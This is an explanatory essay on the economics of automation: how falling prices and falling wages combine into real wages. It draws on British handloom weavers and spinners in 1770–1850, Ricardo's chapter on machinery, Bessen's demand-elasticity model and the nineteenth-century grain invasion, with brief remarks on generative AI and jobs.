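# Falling prices or falling wages: who gains when automation makes goods cheap

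## How cheaper goods and lower pay add up to a real wage

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines or software. It usually lowers the cost of what the machines make, and also the price where sellers compete. It can also lower the pay of the people who used to do the work. Both effects appeared with the cotton machinery of the eighteenth century. Since 2022, generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, has raised the question of whether the same will happen in office work. Most people are both workers and buyers, so automation can hurt them by lowering their pay while helping them by lowering prices. Working out whether they gain overall takes some simple arithmetic and many facts about what they earn and buy.

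### From pay to purchasing power

The nominal wage is pay in money, and the real wage is what that money will buy. *The supply side of the macroeconomy*, from the online textbook CORE Econ, writes the real wage as W/P, the nominal wage W divided by the price level P. If pay rises 3% while prices rise 5%, the real wage falls even though the nominal wage has risen.

P stands for many prices, and they do not count equally. A good's budget share is the fraction of a household's spending that goes to it, and a price matters to the household in proportion to that share. For small changes this gives a simple identity:

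% change in real wage ≈ % change in nominal wage − the sum, over all goods, of (budget share × % change in price)

The identity works for any pattern of price changes, but a fall in one good's relative price is different from deflation, which is a fall in the general price level. The relative price of cloth is its price compared with the prices of bread, rent and everything else. If bread and rent go up 5% and the price of cloth stays the same, cloth becomes relatively cheaper during inflation. If every price and every wage falls 10%, that is deflation, but relative prices and real wages don't change.

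### The weaver's sums

Suppose new machines cut the price of cloth by 80%. Households spend 10% of their money on cloth, other prices do not change, and a weaver's pay halves. The household's usual basket of goods now costs 8% less (10% of 80%). Subtracting the fall in prices from the fall in pay gives the weaver a loss of 42%, which is slightly off because subtracting percentages is accurate only for small changes. Dividing the new pay level by the new price level gives the exact result. The weaver's real wage is now about 0.54 of what it was (0.50 ÷ 0.92), a fall of about 46%. A worker in another trade whose pay has not changed is about 9% better off (1 ÷ 0.92 is about 1.09).

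The weaver, whose pay has halved, breaks even only if the cost of the basket also halves. If the price of cloth falls by 80%, cloth would have to take up 62.5% of spending (50 ÷ 80) for that to happen. Few households have ever spent that much on anything but food. In general, the break-even budget share is the percentage cut in pay divided by the percentage cut in price, so a 10% pay cut with the same price cut would need a share of only 12.5%. If pay falls by a larger percentage than the price does, even a worker who buys nothing else is worse off.

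The fixed basket is a simplification, since people buy more cloth when it is cheap. Maximilian Kasy's lecture notes *Changing Prices* show that this change in spending can be ignored when the price cut is small. The benefit to a household is then the amount it already buys times the fall in price. The household had already balanced its spending between cloth and other goods, so switching a little toward cloth brings almost no extra benefit.

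An 80% price cut is large, so the fixed basket understates the benefit of cheap cloth. If households kept spending a tenth of their money on cloth and bought far more of it, the cost of being as well off as before would fall by about 15% instead of 8%. The weaver's real wage would still fall by about 41%, while the other worker's would rise by about 17%. The break-even share would drop to about 43%.

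Kasy's formula also covers households that sell the good, because it uses the amount a household buys minus the amount it sells. A farming family that eats some of its own grain and sells the rest loses when grain gets cheaper. Since every family buys and sells a different mix of goods, each in effect has its own price index.

### The wage the employer sees

Employers care about a different ratio, the product wage, which is the nominal wage divided by the price of what the worker makes. It measures how much output the employer must sell to cover an hour of the worker's time. In the example, the weaver's pay falls to half its old level and the price of cloth falls to a fifth, so the product wage rises to 2.5 times its old level even though the weaver is much poorer.

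The two measures differ because cloth is everything the weaver makes but only a tenth of what the weaver buys. This difference also explains why a pay cut may not save a job. Leaving aside the cost of yarn, an employer can afford the new product wage only if output per hour has risen about two and a half times. A weaver using a new machine may produce that much, but one using a hand loom produces no more than before and is too expensive to employ even at half pay.

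Recent American data show the same split. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compared hourly compensation (pay plus benefits) with productivity in 183 industries from 1987 to 2015. In computer manufacturing, compensation rose 14.0% a year measured against the price of the industry's own output, but fell 3.4% a year measured against consumer prices. In fibre, yarn and thread mills, it rose 1.4% a year on the first measure and fell 0.3% on the second. The computer figures are extreme partly because statisticians count a more powerful machine as a cheaper one. These figures are also averages across everyone working in the industry at the time, so a changing mix of jobs may explain some of the fall.

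For the whole economy, the gap is narrower but runs in the same direction. In *Three Wages and Two Prices*, Pencavel (2025) studied American non-farm workers from 1948 to 2019. Output prices rose about 0.74% for every 1% rise in consumer prices, so the real cost of labour to employers rose faster than workers' buying power. With output held constant, a 1% rise in the product wage went with about 0.5% fewer hours worked, while a 1% rise in the consumption wage (the real wage as defined above) went with almost no change. These are correlations in yearly national data, and the two wages usually moved together, so their effects are hard to separate. But the result fits the theory that employers base hiring on the product wage.

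Pencavel describes "sliding scale" contracts in some British and American industries of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A formula raised or lowered workers' pay with the price of what they made, usually within limits. This held steady the product wage, which is the employer's labour cost measured in units of output. When the price fell, workers' pay fell too, and they recovered only a small part of the loss by paying less for the product themselves.

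### When cheaper output means more jobs

A price cut also changes how much people buy, and therefore how many workers the trade needs. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. The economist James Bessen (2019) built a short model around this elasticity in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*.

Let A be output per worker, w the wage and p the price. In a competitive market where labour is the only cost, p = w/A. If buyers want a quantity D(p), the industry needs L = D(p)/A workers. If A rises by 1% and the wage stays the same, each yard of cloth takes about 1% less labour, which on its own would cut employment by 1%. But the price also falls by about 1%, which raises sales by about ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore changes by about ε − 1 percent, growing if ε is above one and shrinking if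 it is below.

Bessen estimated the elasticity for three American industries at the start and end of long runs of data:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

All three industries added workers for decades as they automated, then shed them as automation continued. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. The broadwoven cloth industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Trade accounts for some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s.

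The explanation is that demand becomes saturated. Bessen points out in *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing, so a lower price greatly increased demand. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had full closets, cloth-covered sofas and curtains. In the model, each use of cloth has a value to the buyer, who buys for every use worth more than the price. A price cut adds many new uses when the price is high, but few when it is low, because buyers already have cloth for most uses. For several common distributions of these values, the elasticity of demand is above one at high prices and below one at low prices. In the simplest of them, the exponential distribution, the elasticity is proportional to the price, so halving the price halves the elasticity.

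The model accounts for over 98% of the variation in consumption per head, but a flexible curve will often fit a series that climbs for a century and then levels off. Bessen calls the elasticities very rough, and the model leaves out substitutes and business cycles. The better evidence is that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in the decades when jobs multiplied and in the decades when they disappeared. The speed of automation therefore cannot explain why jobs stopped growing and began to disappear, so something on the demand side must have changed.

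The rule covers only the number of jobs, not who holds them or what they pay. English bootmaking had about 220,000 workers in 1851, before the sewing machine arrived, and 213,000 in 1911. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, which reports research by the economic historian Hillary Vipond, about two-thirds of the old craft jobs disappeared over those sixty years and almost as many factory jobs replaced them. Nearly half of the new jobs were in just two counties. Most of the existing craftsmen kept their work, while the next generation went elsewhere. A faster change would have left less time for that shift.

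The rule also assumes that people still do part of the work. If machines do all of it, extra demand creates no jobs, as Bessen says. Past automation rarely went that far. Of 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, he attributes the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. AI may go further, and then an elasticity just above one offers little protection. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for positions. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5, by 0.7 points when it is 4, and by a statistically negligible 0.3 points when it is 8. AI ends up with about a third of the work in each case, but when elasticity is high, firms grow enough to put the AI workers into new positions instead of existing ones. The numbers depend on the simulation's set-up, but they give a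 reason not to treat an elasticity of one as a safe threshold.

Software is a current test case. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, finds that since 2022 output per American developer has grown 6.0% a year and software output about 9.3%, so the number of developers has risen, by more than 400,000. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, find that growth in coding jobs has slowed sharply since ChatGPT appeared, and that slow growth in the industries employing coders does not explain it. Both can be right, since a total can keep rising while its growth slows. Bessen's figures show demand growing faster than productivity, but they don't separate the effect of lower prices from that of new products or higher incomes, so they don't yet measure the price elasticity of demand.

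### Who can gain or lose

A price cut affects more people than the weaver and the worker in another trade. One person can belong to several of the groups below, as a displaced worker with a mortgage does.

- Buyers gain in proportion to how much of the good they buy, if sellers pass the saving on. A seller with few rivals can keep some of it as a wider markup, the gap between price and the cost of making one more unit.
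- Displaced workers get the same price cut as everybody else and set it against lost pay. Britain's handloom weavers are the best-known losers on this count.
- Other workers gain if their pay holds. It may not, because displaced workers look for jobs in their trades. On the other hand, the money that households save on cloth gets spent on something, and that can raise the demand for other people's labour.
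- Owners of machines profit while the machines are scarce, and less once competitors have bought them too. Their gain can be large where machines take over a great deal of work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the share of American income paid as wages falls from 60% to 45%.
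- Landowners lose when the cheaper good is something their land produces, such as grain. They gain when people spend their savings on housing, because the supply of land does not grow to meet them.
- Inventors gain for as long as a patent or a secret keeps imitators out.
- Debtors lose and creditors gain if the general price level falls, because a debt fixed in money then takes more goods, or more hours of work, to repay.

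## Cotton in Britain, 1770–1850: cheap cloth, ruined weavers and dear food

To make cotton cloth, spinners twist raw fibre into yarn, and weavers interlace the yarn on a loom. In Britain, machines took over spinning in the last decades of the eighteenth century, but they didn't take over most of the weaving until after 1820. In between, weavers had plenty of cheap yarn and almost no machines to compete with, and many earned a very good living before their pay collapsed.

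### Cheap yarn and the women who had spun it

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780. A bigger mule took 1,000 hours around 1790, and power-assisted mules took 300 around 1795. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, take these figures from the historian S. D. Chapman. Cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7–8% in 1811–13, and by 1814–16 it made up 42% of exports by value.

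Demand for yarn grew fast enough for the spinning factories to keep hiring, and their workforce rose from 60,000 in 1788 to 115,000 in 1820. But around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, had spun wool, cotton or flax at home, according to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Nearly all of them were women. In an earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, Schneider estimated that spinning employed up to a fifth of women and children. In 1851, less than 1% of the population held the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

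Nobody counted the unemployed at the time, so Schneider compares descriptions of local work. The travel writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes what work there was for women. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work and 14% reported none. Among the places that appear in both sources, only one had been short of women's work in Young's day, but half were by 1834. The 1834 replies came from local officials answering questions about poverty, and they don't show how many women wanted work. Still, several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

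Many people at the time thought that spinning machines had done little harm. Cotton workers rioted against them in 1779 and then stopped. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond explained that the growing trade soon absorbed those who lost work, many of them into weaving. But *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2016) quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who visited the Cotswold villages that used to spin for the blanket makers of Witney. In the 1820s he found that the work had gone and that the women and girls had nothing to replace it. Both accounts can be true, because the new weaving jobs were concentrated in Lancashire, while women had spun wool all over the country.

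### The weavers' good years and the invention of the power loom

Somebody had to weave all the new yarn. Weaving plain cotton was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could be done at home, so people crowded into it. The statistician George Henry Wood, writing in 1910, put the number of cotton handloom weavers at 108,000 in 1788, 184,000 in 1806 and 240,000 in 1820. Their pay rose too. Wood's figures, as Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reports them, have a weaver earning 75 pence a week in 1770 and 276 pence in the peak year, 1805. (There were 12 pence in a shilling and 240 in a pound.)

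Weavers earned a set price per piece of cloth, so their weekly income varied with speed and effort. Allen checks the estimates of their earnings by taking the price of a standard cotton cloth and subtracting the cost of the yarn and the costs and income of the manufacturer, who supplied the yarn and sold the cloth. The remainder is the weaver's payment for a piece. A good weaver made about two pieces a week, each 29 yards long. By this method, weavers earned about as much as building labourers around 1770 and again in the late 1780s, and pulled well ahead only from the late 1790s. Acemoglu and Johnson date the "golden age" earlier, from about 1780 to 1800.

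Allen argues that these high earnings made the power loom worth inventing. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, had started on a mechanical loom in 1784 and spent about £30,000 without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded with a design patented in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, his loom passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver managed 65. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and the women who tended it earned less than handloom weavers. Another new machine prepared the yarn in advance, so one woman with an assistant could look after two looms.

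To see how much the weavers' pay mattered, Allen calculates the profits of a mill with 100 power looms, using average prices for 1800–14. The mill would have earned the 10–15% return investors wanted with looms running at 36 to 38 passes a minute, very close to the speed at which Horrocks's loom came into use. Allen then repeats the calculation as if handloom weavers had earned no more than building labourers. A piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279, and the power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to earn the same return, a speed Allen dates to 1822. Without the boom in handloom weaving, inventors would have had to improve the power loom for much longer before it earned them anything.

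Irish linen gives some support to this argument. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, and by the 1840s they had driven most of Britain's cotton handloom weavers out of business, but linen manufacturers in low-wage Ulster still used handlooms. They switched after the famine of the 1840s, when the population fell and wages rose. This is evidence about when employers buy an existing machine. High pay explains why a crude loom could earn money in 1803 better than it explains why somebody first thought of building it, since Cartwright began work on his loom before the best years for weavers.

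### What brought the weavers' pay down

Wood's figures, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, show the change in both pay and employment:

| Year | Handloom weaver's weekly pay | Handloom weavers | Power-loom workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 pence | 184,000 | few |
| 1815 | about 165 pence | 200,000–220,000 | 3,000–10,000 |
| 1820 | 99 pence | 240,000 | 11,000 |
| 1830–31 | 75 pence | 240,000 | 56,000 |

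The pay figure for 1815 is an inference. Acemoglu and Johnson give an average of 150 pence for all cotton workers that year, and factory workers earned about 120 pence throughout the period, so weavers must have earned about 165.

Weavers' money pay fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson say that their real wages "more than halved", which is correct and slightly cautious. Factory workers' money pay hardly changed over these years, yet their real pay fell by about 10%. This implies that consumer prices rose by about 14%, which would put the fall in weavers' real wages at about 64%. The result does not depend much on the choice of price index. A parliamentary committee of 1835 collected evidence of a similar fall. In 1797–1804 a weaver's weekly earnings bought 100 pounds of flour or 55 pounds of meat. By 1818–25 the buying power of those earnings, averaged over four foods,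 had fallen by 63%. Weavers petitioning for help had some reason to exaggerate their poverty, but unsympathetic observers also described it.

Acemoglu and Johnson also claim that real earnings fell to about a quarter of their golden-age level, but this claim is less secure. It seems to rest on a report that weavers once earned 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week. Money pay in 1820 was 36% of Wood's peak of 276 pence, or roughly a third after allowing for higher prices.

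MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* claims more than the numbers support when it says that the power loom spread between 1800 and 1820 and that wages collapsed "as a result". About half of the fall in weavers' money pay from 1806 to 1820 had happened by 1815. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, and 14,150 in 1820. If those looms ran at the speeds and hours that Allen reports, and the hand weavers worked full time, the machines made about a tenth of the cloth in 1820. Piece rates for muslin, a light cotton cloth, were already falling at Bolton after 1800, when power looms could weave only coarse calico.

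Overcrowding also pushed down weavers' pay. The number of handloom weavers grew by 30% between 1806 and 1820, even as their pay fell, because weaving was easy to take up and Lancashire had little other work. The end of the wars with France in 1815 probably made this worse by sending soldiers and sailors home to look for jobs. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of weavers could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 27 in 1816. Machines still contributed, since mechanical spinning had created the boom that drew so many people into weaving. Manufacturers may also have used the prospect of power looms to push down piece rates before they owned many, though these figures can't show that.

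The power loom's effect is much clearer after 1820. By the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms. Handloom weavers' pay fell by another quarter in the 1820s, and their jobs then fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 40,000 in 1850. The cotton industry employed about 370,000 people in both 1820 and 1850, but by 1850 nearly nine-tenths of them worked in factories. In the early years, the factories had hired mostly women and children. Some weavers refused factory work because they valued their independence, and others couldn't get it because factories were hiring too slowly before the 1820s.

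Cheaper cloth could do very little to make up for this. In Allen's figures for 1800–14, yarn made up about 189 of the 279 pence that a piece of cloth cost, so cloth would have been less than a third cheaper even if weavers had worked for nothing. Clothing was only 8% of a working family's spending in one standard price index and 12% in another. If clothes had been free in 1820 and all other prices had stayed at their 1806 level, a weaver would still have been more than 50% worse off.

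### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819, the year he entered Parliament, the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". In an earlier essay he had written that better machines tended to raise real wages. But in 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. There he argued that replacing people with machines was often "very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

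His argument starts with a capitalist who runs a farm and also makes other necessities. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, quote the example in full:

1. The capitalist owns £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is a stock of food and other necessities, which pays the year's wages. The workers produce £15,000 worth of necessities, enough to replace the stock and leave a profit of £2,000.
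2. The next year, half the workers build a machine instead. It is worth £7,500, and the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. Everyone still has a job, and the capitalist is as rich as before.
3. After taking the usual £2,000 profit, the capitalist has only £5,500 left to pay wages. The wage fund has shrunk by 58%, so most of the workers lose their jobs.

From then on, the machine and the remaining workers need to produce goods worth only £7,500 a year to replace the wage fund and pay the same profit. Total output has halved, but the owner's profit is unchanged, so he has no reason to object. Ricardo had come to see that employment depends on total output, while owners care only about what remains after wages. He added that the owner's £2,000 might buy more if the machine made goods cheaper. The workers who had lost their jobs had no wages to spend at the lower prices.

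In Ricardo's example, the harm comes from using up the wage fund to build a machine, so the example depends on special conditions. Freni and Salvadori identify them by rebuilding the example with modern production theory. It works if the machine makes something that workers don't buy, or if it improves farming on good land but not on the worst land in use, in which case landlords collect the gain as higher rent. When the machine makes cloth that workers wear, the profit rate generally changes, and Ricardo's numbers hold only where the old and new methods are about equally profitable. This makes it hard to read the chapter as a description of the cotton industry.

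Spending by the rich can also create jobs to replace those lost. In Freni and Salvadori's version, total employment recovers if landlords gain at least £8,250 in rent and spend it on goods made by labour alone. Ricardo similarly wrote that workers should want the rich to hire servants rather than buy luxuries.

Historians disagree about why Ricardo changed his mind, and by how much. Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress influenced him, though they admit that nobody has found a particular moment when he changed his view. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, and in August 1819, when weavers were angry, troops broke up a huge meeting for political reform in Manchester, the "Peterloo Massacre". An 1817 pamphlet by John Barton may also have influenced him. It made an argument similar to Ricardo's later one, but Ricardo rejected it in a letter that year. Ramirez (2019),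 in *Marx and Ricardo on machinery*, describes a substantial reversal between the first and third editions. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Ricardo seems to take both sides of the question, sometimes within the same chapter. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues read him as expecting higher productivity to raise saving, and eventually the demand for labour. The text better supports a warning that machines can hurt workers, perhaps for a long time, than a prediction that they always will.

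### Engels' pause

Most British workers were not weavers, and their pay did not collapse, but it hardly rose. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, named this period after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845. In the estimates Allen used, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

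Allen explains the change with a model of the whole economy. Its main assumption is that producers could not easily swap capital for labour. In the model, new technology has the same effect as adding workers, who need more machines, buildings and houses. Capital therefore becomes scarce, and profits rise while wages stand still. Workers save nothing, but capitalists save about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits pay for more investment. By the middle of the century there is enough capital to match the new technology, and wages start to rise with productivity. When Allen runs the model without population growth, wages do not stall, because the economy has fewer extra workers to equip.

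Whether the pause appears depends on which estimate of real wages is used. Charles Feinstein's estimate, a rise of 12% between 1780 and 1840, is the lowest of four that Crafts mentions. Allen's revision of Feinstein's prices raises it to 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf get 35%. Gregory Clark's figures show a rise of 46.5%, which would be faster than the growth of output per worker. Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal wages?* (2019) uses the pay of workers hired by the year and finds that estimates based on daily wages understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

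Feinstein and Clark largely agree about money wages and differ mainly over prices after 1815, with much of the disagreement about bread. Clark estimated the price of bread from the price of wheat because he suspected that the quality of loaves had fallen. Allen used recorded bread prices, since the law fixed the weight and quality of a standard loaf. He also showed that Clark had at first given bread too little weight in his index, partly by relying on a political pamphlet of 1734. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, whose evidence on bread is more direct. Clark's index still shows a pause in real wage growth, but a milder one.

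### Was dear food to blame?

In May 2026, The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) challenged the usual account. It argued that workers' pay did keep up with the prices of what Britain produced. Living standards suffered because war and tariffs on imported grain made food expensive, so the villains were "politicians, not machines". The argument draws on Crafts, who divided the same money wages by two different sets of prices. One was the cost of living. The other was the average price of everything the country produced, which gives a product wage for the whole economy. All the figures below are set at 100 in 1770 and rounded to whole numbers:

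| Year | Product wage | Real wage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 98 | 109 | 104 |
| 1800 | 104 | 109 | 114 |
| 1810 | 110 | 110 | 119 |
| 1820 | 112 | 112 | 116 |
| 1830 | 124 | 114 | 125 |
| 1840 | 140 | 127 | 144 |
| 1850 | 165 | 149 | 154 |

The first part of the claim holds for 1790 to 1840, the years The Economist discusses. The product wage rose by 43%, output per worker by 38% and the real wage by only 16%. It does not hold for the start of the Industrial Revolution, because the product wage rose by 4% between 1770 and 1800 while output per worker rose by 14%.

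Labour's share of national income is the product wage divided by output per worker, so a calculation based on the cost of living can show labour's share falling when it is not. Crafts finds that the share went from 61% in 1770 to 56% in 1800 and back to 59% in 1840. Capital's share rose from 17% to 28%, but mostly at the expense of landowners. Allen had found labour's share falling to 49% by 1840. He also reported a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841 using money values, which need no price index, so he and Crafts disagree about the size of the economy as well as about prices. Crafts had newer national income figures.

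The second part of the claim, about food, is harder to establish. In Allen's price index, food made up about three-quarters of a working family's spending and clothing 8%. A 10% rise in food prices therefore cost such a family nearly as much as it would have saved if clothes had become free. From 1790 to 1840 the cost of living rose about 23% more than the prices of British output. Roughly half of that gap opened between 1790 and 1810, when Britain was mostly at war with France and had some very bad harvests, which fits The Economist's account.

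Most of the rest of the gap opened in the 1820s, after the war. By then the Corn Laws restricted grain imports. The law of 1815 kept foreign wheat off the market until the British price reached 80 shillings a quarter (about 480 pounds in weight), and from 1828 a sliding duty replaced the ban. But Crafts attributes the gap to the falling price of exports such as cotton cloth, and does not mention the Corn Laws. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by 44% relative to the price of imports, so much of the benefit of cheap cotton went to buyers abroad. This fall in export prices would have widened the gap between the two wage measures even without the Corn Laws.

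None of these figures separates the effect of the tariffs from the effects of harvests, war and a growing population. Allen sets the Corn Laws aside because his model reproduces the pause without them, but this does not show that they had no effect. Real wages rose by 11% in the 1830s, while the laws were still in force, and by 17% in the 1840s, when Parliament repealed them.

Slow growth mattered at least as much as dear food. Output per worker rose by only 25% in the sixty years after 1770, so even workers who got their full share could not have gained much. Population was also growing at more than 1% a year. Crafts calculates that if wages had responded to this growth as they did in earlier centuries, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820, and considers the small actual rise a good result.

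The Economist's average also hides how much the workers hurt most by machines lost. Consumer prices explain very little of the weavers' loss, since their money wages fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820. The article also says that new technology has never put large numbers of people out of work for a long time, but Schneider's hand spinners are strong evidence against this. It adds that the mix of jobs in Britain changed little until the 1850s. The spinners are easy to miss in that comparison, because few of these women had a formal occupation to record.

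### Bargaining power and the vote

Acemoglu and Johnson blame politics too, but for a different reason. They argue that higher productivity raises pay only when technology creates enough new work and workers have the power to demand a share. British workers had little such power. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together, while factory owners could agree not to hire anyone who had left another local employer. Their article came out two years before The Economist's and is not a direct reply to it, but the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative repeated the argument in May 2026.

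They also point to losses that real wages leave out, which could give a factory worker a worse life than a handloom weaver who earned less. The historian E. P. Thompson described weaving families who worked together at home and chose when to stop for a meal. Factory workers worked long, fixed hours under close supervision and lived in crowded towns where disease spread easily. In one part of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 toilets.

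The case for bargaining power is strongest inside the cotton industry. Factory workers earned 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 in 1820, while their machines improved and some owners made fortunes. But the record of profits is incomplete, and competition would have led mills to pass some of the savings on to buyers. The case is weaker for the whole economy if Crafts is right that labour's share of income did not fall after 1800.

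Legal rights might not have saved the handloom weavers. Their pay kept falling after Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824, though Parliament restricted unions again a year later. Weavers worked in scattered cottages and almost anyone could join the trade, which would have made it hard to hold out for better piece rates. Real wages in Britain rose by 30% between 1830 and 1850, before most working men could vote.

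Political power may have mattered more for the price of bread. The Parliament that passed the Corn Law of 1815 mainly represented landowners, who gained from expensive grain. Most of the people who paid the higher prices had no vote, and still had none when Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846.

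## Cheap grain in Europe, 1870–1913: why British workers gained and others lost

After Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, the duty on foreign wheat fell to a token shilling a quarter by 1849 and was abolished in 1869. Wheat did not become cheap straight away. The official market average was 40 shillings a quarter in 1850, 72 in 1854 and 64 in 1867, according to the series Sharp (2009) uses to study British protection in *Wheat, Globalization and Economic History*. The price then began a long fall, reaching 27 shillings in 1903. Most prices were falling for much of this time, but wheat fell further than most. Historians call this the grain invasion because so much of the new supply came from across the Atlantic.

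### What made grain cheap

Transatlantic freight rates fell by around 70% between 1840 and 1914 as steamships became faster, bigger and more reliable, according to Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg's *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (2024). After the American Civil War ended in 1865, railways spread through the Midwest and connected its farms to the ports. Canada and Argentina built similar networks. Between 1800 and 1840, wheat had cost about twice as much in Britain as in the United States, though the gap varied widely from year to year. O'Rourke and Williamson's *From Malthus to Ohlin* (2002) shows that the gap was negligible by 1913.

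The railways probably mattered more than the ships. Sharp splits the price gap between Liverpool and the average American wheat farm into an ocean part and an overland part, and finds that most of the narrowing after 1866 happened inside the United States. The cost of the ocean crossing stayed at roughly the same share of the price of wheat throughout the period, while the share for the journey from Chicago to New York fell. Ocean freight rates could still have fallen steeply, because the price of wheat was falling too.

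Cheap transport made it worth farming land that had been too far from any market. Over the nineteenth century, the centre of American wheat growing moved from New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia to the Midwest, and then to Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas. Settlers there planted new varieties of wheat that suited the drier, colder plains, and farm machinery let each family work more land. The last year in which British farmers grew more wheat than American farmers was 1855. By the 1920s the American crop was regularly more than fifteen times as large as the British crop.

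In the usual account, cheaper transport closes a price gap from both ends. The price falls for the buyer in Liverpool and rises for the farmer in America, so both gain. Sharp doubts this, partly because American farmers spent these decades protesting about their situation. The table gives Sharp's estimates of the yearly change in wheat prices, with the change in each country's wholesale prices for comparison:

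| Where the wheat was sold | Wheat price | All wholesale prices | Relative price of wheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool (American wheat) | −2.35% | about −1.8% | −0.6% |
| Chicago | −1.72% | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| Average American farm | −2.12% | −2.0% | −0.1% |

A wheat farmer who stayed near Chicago got a slightly better price each year, after adjusting for the general fall in prices. The average adjusted price for American wheat farmers stayed about level while output soared, because more of the crop came from the distant plains, where prices were lowest. Sharp calculates this average by weighting each state's farm price by the amount of wheat grown there.

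Immigration kept the price from rising. Whenever wheat became more profitable, more settlers arrived and ploughed more land, and their crops pushed the price back down. In the long run, American farmers would supply almost any amount of wheat at the same real price. They could not keep the savings from cheaper transport, because anybody who could reach the frontier could compete with them. Most of the savings therefore went to buyers in Europe, and some to people who already owned land near the new railways.

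In an earlier paper, *Pushing Wheat*, Sharp used data for 1838 to 1913 to try to separate the effect of growing American supply from that of falling trade barriers. A 1% rise in the American wheat crop went with a rise of about 3.1% in British imports of American wheat, while a 1% fall in barriers went with a rise of only about 0.3%. But the calculation counts only tariffs and ocean freight as barriers, so it includes the effect of American railways in the growth of supply. The early crop figures are also weak, and Sharp later warned that American production data from before 1866 could not support this kind of statistical work. The estimates are better evidence that ships alone did not cause the grain invasion than of how much each cause contributed.

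Machinery contributed to the grain invasion, but for Europe the invasion was mainly a trade shock. It resembled automation in its effects on prices and pay. An English farm labourer whose employer could not match the price of Dakota wheat was in much the same position as one whose employer had bought a machine, and cheaper bread helped families whether trade or machinery had lowered its price.

The comparison with automation is weaker on where the work and money went. People in America still grew the wheat, so much of the work moved abroad, whereas a machine at home can remove it altogether. Britain also paid for its imports largely by selling manufactured goods and services abroad, which created work for other people in Britain. When a machine does the work, the payment goes to its owner, who might not spend it on things that people make.

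### Cheaper bread against lower pay

When grain prices fall, farmers hire fewer labourers. Those who lose their jobs look for work in the towns, where competition for jobs can lower the wages of people already working there.

Economists usually work out who gains and who loses from cheaper food with the specific factors model, which O'Rourke and Williamson (1999) describe in *The Heckscher-Ohlin Model between 1400 and 2000*. In this model, farms use land and labour to grow food, and factories use capital and labour to make goods. Workers can move between the two, but land can only be used for farming. When the price of food falls, rents fall by a larger percentage than the price does, because the land has no other use. Wages fall by a smaller percentage than the price, because workers can move to factories.

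Suppose wages fall by β% for every 1% fall in the price of grain, and grain takes up a share θ of workers' spending. For small changes:

% change in real wage ≈ (β − θ) × % change in grain price

The grain price falls here, so real wages rise if θ is larger than β and fall if θ is smaller. If the number of workers in the country is fixed, and every employer cuts hiring by the same percentage when the product wage rises by 1%, then β is the share of the workforce that grows grain. In that case, workers gain from cheap grain if grain is a larger share of their spending than of their jobs.

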